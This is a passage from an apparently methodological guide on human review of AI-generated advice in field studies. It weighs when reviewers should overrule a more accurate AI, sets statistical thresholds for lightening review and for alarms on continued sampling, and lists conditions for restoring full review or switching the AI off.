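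The trial also suggests that neither kind of outcome is enough on its own. Better notes didn't clearly benefit patients, so graders' scores can make a tool look more useful than it is. But harm to participants is usually too rare to measure well. A trial would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that review cuts a 2% rate of harm to 1.5%, and more if each reviewer handles many of them. Most researchers will have to rely on seeded errors and graded samples, and monitor participants' outcomes mainly for signs of harm.

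### Who should have the last word

Letting a reviewer overrule a more accurate AI seems counterproductive. Suppose both judge whether a farmer should spray, the AI is right 98% of the time and the reviewer 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree on 116, and the AI would be right in 98 of those. If the reviewer always insisted on their own view, the number of errors would rise from 20 to 100.

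The 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses support this argument, at least on average. Researchers who keep such a reviewer in charge because human control sounds safer expose participants to avoidable mistakes.

Participants deserve an accountable person who can explain a decision, apologise and put things right, and the law sometimes requires a human who can intervene. A named investigator can take responsibility for the whole system without rewriting individual drafts. Accountability is a poor reason to let someone make the advice worse, and it is unfair to blame a reviewer for errors that people in their position usually miss.

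A better argument for review is that reviewers may have local knowledge the AI lacks. The credit study by Costello and colleagues found that human judgement helped where the model had the least information, and the Chinese officers added value by learning about borrowers' families. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall may still know that the nearest shop has closed or that the borrower has just lost a job. This argument is weaker if the team can give the AI the same facts, so reviewers should record them where the system can use them.

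The third reply is that a reviewer who makes many small errors may still be worth having if they stop one fatal dose. This is the best reason to keep a human check on dangerous advice, but it holds only if reviewers catch such errors. The students at ETH were worse at correcting large errors than small ones. A team that relies on this argument should plant severe errors as a separate test and report what share of them reviewers catch.

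A sensible compromise is to let any reviewer stop a recommendation, but not let a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI replace it alone. In the spraying example, the 116 disagreements would go to a specialist. If the specialist is right 95% of the time, about six of those decisions would be wrong. With the two cases in which the AI and the reviewer were both wrong, the total is about eight errors, compared with 20 for the AI alone. This requires 116 specialist decisions and delays the advice to those farmers, so it works best for advice that can wait.

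### Reducing review and restoring it

A team should set the conditions for lighter review in the protocol, before it knows how well the AI performs. The decision to lighten review should depend on the AI's measured error rate for each kind of output and on the harm an error could do. The figures here are starting points and assume that experts grade a random sample of the AI's original drafts.

| Worst plausible harm | Evidence needed | Lightest review allowed |
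|---|---|---|
| Minor | No errors in 60 drafts (true rate below about 5%) | A small random sample |
| Moderate | No errors in 300 drafts (below about 1%) | A 10% random sample, soon after delivery |
| Severe | No severe errors in 3,000 drafts (below about 0.1%) | One reader instead of two, still before release |

One error doesn't have to end the process, but the team then needs about 475 drafts instead of 300 to keep the upper limit at about 1%. Many studies will never collect 3,000 graded drafts on a dangerous subject, and those should keep full review.

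Tests may also show that review causes more harm than it prevents. The team should first try to improve the review with better information, clearer standards or different reviewers. If that fails, the team should stop reviewing that kind of advice, or stop giving it if the unreviewed drafts are too dangerous.

Sampling has to continue after review becomes lighter. Suppose experts check 60 of 600 drafts a day and the AI is normally wrong 1% of the time. They will find at least one error on about half of days. If the alarm is set at four errors in one day, it will go off by chance less than once in 250 days. If the error rate suddenly jumps to 5%, the alarm will take about three days on average to go off, and by then roughly 75 wrong recommendations will have reached participants unchecked. For advice that could do moderate harm, that many errors might justify a larger sample or a lower alarm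 threshold.

There is little published guidance on when to bring full review back. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for AI agents in drug development in which the level of risk determines how closely to monitor a system and what should trigger revalidation. They also warn against assuming that human review lowers the risk, and say that this safeguard itself needs testing. The framework draws on a survey of existing guidance and interviews with 18 experts, which do not show whether these measures prevent harm.

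For a study that gives advice, the team should restore full review of the affected outputs on the same day if any of these things happens:

- The model, its instructions or its reference material changes.
- The study adds a new region, language, crop or loan product.
- A participant suffers serious harm, or someone catches a severe error just in time.
- The continuing sample sets off the alarm.

The team can shorten the disruption from a planned update by having experts grade a few hundred of the new model's drafts before any participant sees one. It shouldn't use the old model's record to justify lighter review of the new one. After an incident, the team should keep full review in place until it has found the cause, searched earlier advice for the same fault and collected the required evidence again. The team can restore full review without waiting for the ethics board, but it must wait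 for the board before relaxing review.

A team that cuts its reviewers from seven to two can't suddenly check 600 drafts a day again, so it should keep trained people on call and give them regular practice on drafts seeded with errors. It should also keep the previous version of the model ready to use, if the supplier allows it. If something goes wrong and neither the reviewers nor the older model is available, the team has to switch the AI off.
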